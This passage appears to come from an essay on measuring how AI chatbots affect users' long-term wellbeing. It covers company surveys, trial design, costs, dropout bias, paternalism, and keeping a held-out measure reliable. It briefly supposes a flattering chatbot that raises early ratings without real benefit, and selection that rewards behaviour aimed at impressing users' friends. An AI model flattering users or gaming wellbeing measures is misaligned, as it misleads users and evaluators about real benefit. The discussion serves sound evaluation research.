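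Unlike a six-month trial, tests like these can catch a dangerous response before it reaches anyone, but they can't show how users' lives turn out. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that checks responses against a code for social AI, acknowledges that showing this requires following real users over time.

In 2026 Anthropic announced $5 million for independent research on AI and wellbeing. The accompanying guidance, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, recommends at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and checks against human experts. It also advises against having a model grade itself or related models. Anthropic's tests for sycophancy had used one Claude model to talk to the model under test and another to grade the conversation, with people checking a sample of the grades. The guidance is sensible, but its criteria are for tests of model responses and don't require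 following up with users.

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and promises to measure long-term usefulness better. Return visits are weak evidence of benefit. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with recommender systems, where companies that set out to pursue long-term value mostly measured it by whether users stayed.

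Some developers ask people about their lives. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) reports a survey of over 4,000 ChatGPT users and an automated search of more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues. This work ran alongside MIT and OpenAI's randomised trial on loneliness. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, an updated report on that trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

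Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), about 70% said in March that their lives were going well or very well, and time spent with Claude was almost unrelated to their wellbeing. People who felt in control of their use reported higher wellbeing. Anthropic says the study can't show whether wellbeing affects AI use or the reverse.

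Anthropic ran this survey itself, only 28% of participants completed the second round, and there was no comparison group without Claude. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that a version of Claude also interviewed participants. Even if Anthropic had randomly split the 624 people into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more.

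In Anthropic's study, people who said they had lost a skill since starting to use AI didn't rate their capabilities lower than others did. This looks like response shift, a change in what a question means to respondents. The researchers suggest that many people now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own capabilities. If so, a high rating doesn't show what they could do alone. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes testing people without assistance after they have used AI, which would measure this more directly.

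Outside researchers have some access to company data. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage. But Anthropic paid for the runs and reviewed every output before sharing it, partly to protect users' privacy. Usage data also don't measure how people's lives are going. None of these company studies combines independent questioning, a group without the chatbot and a held-out measure.

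### Delay and cost

The trial takes seven months, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot. The result is still useful if it shows that choosing versions by users' life satisfaction ratings raised those ratings but not friends' reports of users' wellbeing, because the company probably chooses its next version the same way.

Shorter trials can also produce misleading ratings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people may rate a new AI tool highly because it is new, but it also describes a tool that people found more useful once they had learned to use it.

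Evaluators can sometimes estimate a long-term effect without waiting to observe it. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several early outcomes to predict a later one. For a job training programme in California, they used employment over the first six quarters to estimate the effect over nine years. The method assumes that the programme affects the later outcome only through the early ones, and that the early outcomes predict the later one as they did in the data used to build the prediction. A flattering chatbot would break the second assumption if it raised early ratings without the improvements that usually come with them.

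If 70% of participants answer the last survey, close to the 71% in the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, the evaluator has to recruit about 8,970 people to end up with 6,280. Paying each of them $100 for the surveys and $40 a week for the month's break, the weekly rate Zhao and colleagues offered for giving up AI, would cost about $2.3 million. That is nearly half of Anthropic's $5 million programme and more than the $2 million offered in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). A large AI company could afford it, but few university departments could. The cost could also be higher, because people attached to their chatbot may want more than $40 a week.

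### Privacy, dropout and paternalism

The trial asks many personal questions, so the independent body can keep the individual answers and give the company only group averages. It can compare the groups without reading anyone's conversations, and leaving them unread may also make the results more realistic. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, warns that participants may use a chatbot differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations.

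The drawback is that the evaluator learns less about why the chatbot had an effect. Transcripts would suggest which of its behaviors mattered, but the best way to test a behavior is to vary it at random, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth.

Recruiting extra people offsets the smaller sample caused by dropout, but not the bias. Suppose 30% of each group drops out, and the average wellbeing of those who stay exceeds that of those who leave by 0.2 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the comparison group. The trial will then overstate the benefit by 0.06 standard deviations, more than half of the difference it was designed to detect. The evaluator should report how large this difference between the groups would have to be to overturn the result. Paying people to complete the last survey and keeping it short would probably help more than any correction afterwards.

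Another objection is that evaluators would impose their own idea of a good life. A man who likes solitude may not want a chatbot that pushes him to join a choir. Denton and colleagues also note that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode, see why its judgments differ from theirs and be free to overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

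This objection applies more strongly to training than to measurement. A trial that reports loneliness, life satisfaction and progress on people's own goals separately doesn't force anyone to become more sociable. A company makes a more controversial choice when it combines these measures into one score and trains its chatbot to raise that score.

### When the held-out measure starts to guide decisions

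Suppose the company tests two new versions every year and releases the one whose users get better reports from their friends. Over several years, selecting on these reports favours any system behaviour that impresses friends, such as encouraging users to tell people how well they are doing.

Choosing which version to release with a held-out measure puts much less pressure on the measure than training on it does. If versions' scores are normally distributed, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a hundred is 2.5 above it. A company can therefore use a held-out measure for occasional release decisions without quickly making it unreliable.

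The evaluator can slow the process further by choosing measures at random from a larger pool after the company finishes a version, and by telling the company only whether it passed. A few measures should stay the same so that results can be compared from year to year. At least one measure should play no part in release decisions. If it stops improving while the others continue to rise, the company has probably begun to improve its scores more than its users' lives. Once the company changes the chatbot in response, the evaluator will need to hold out another measure.
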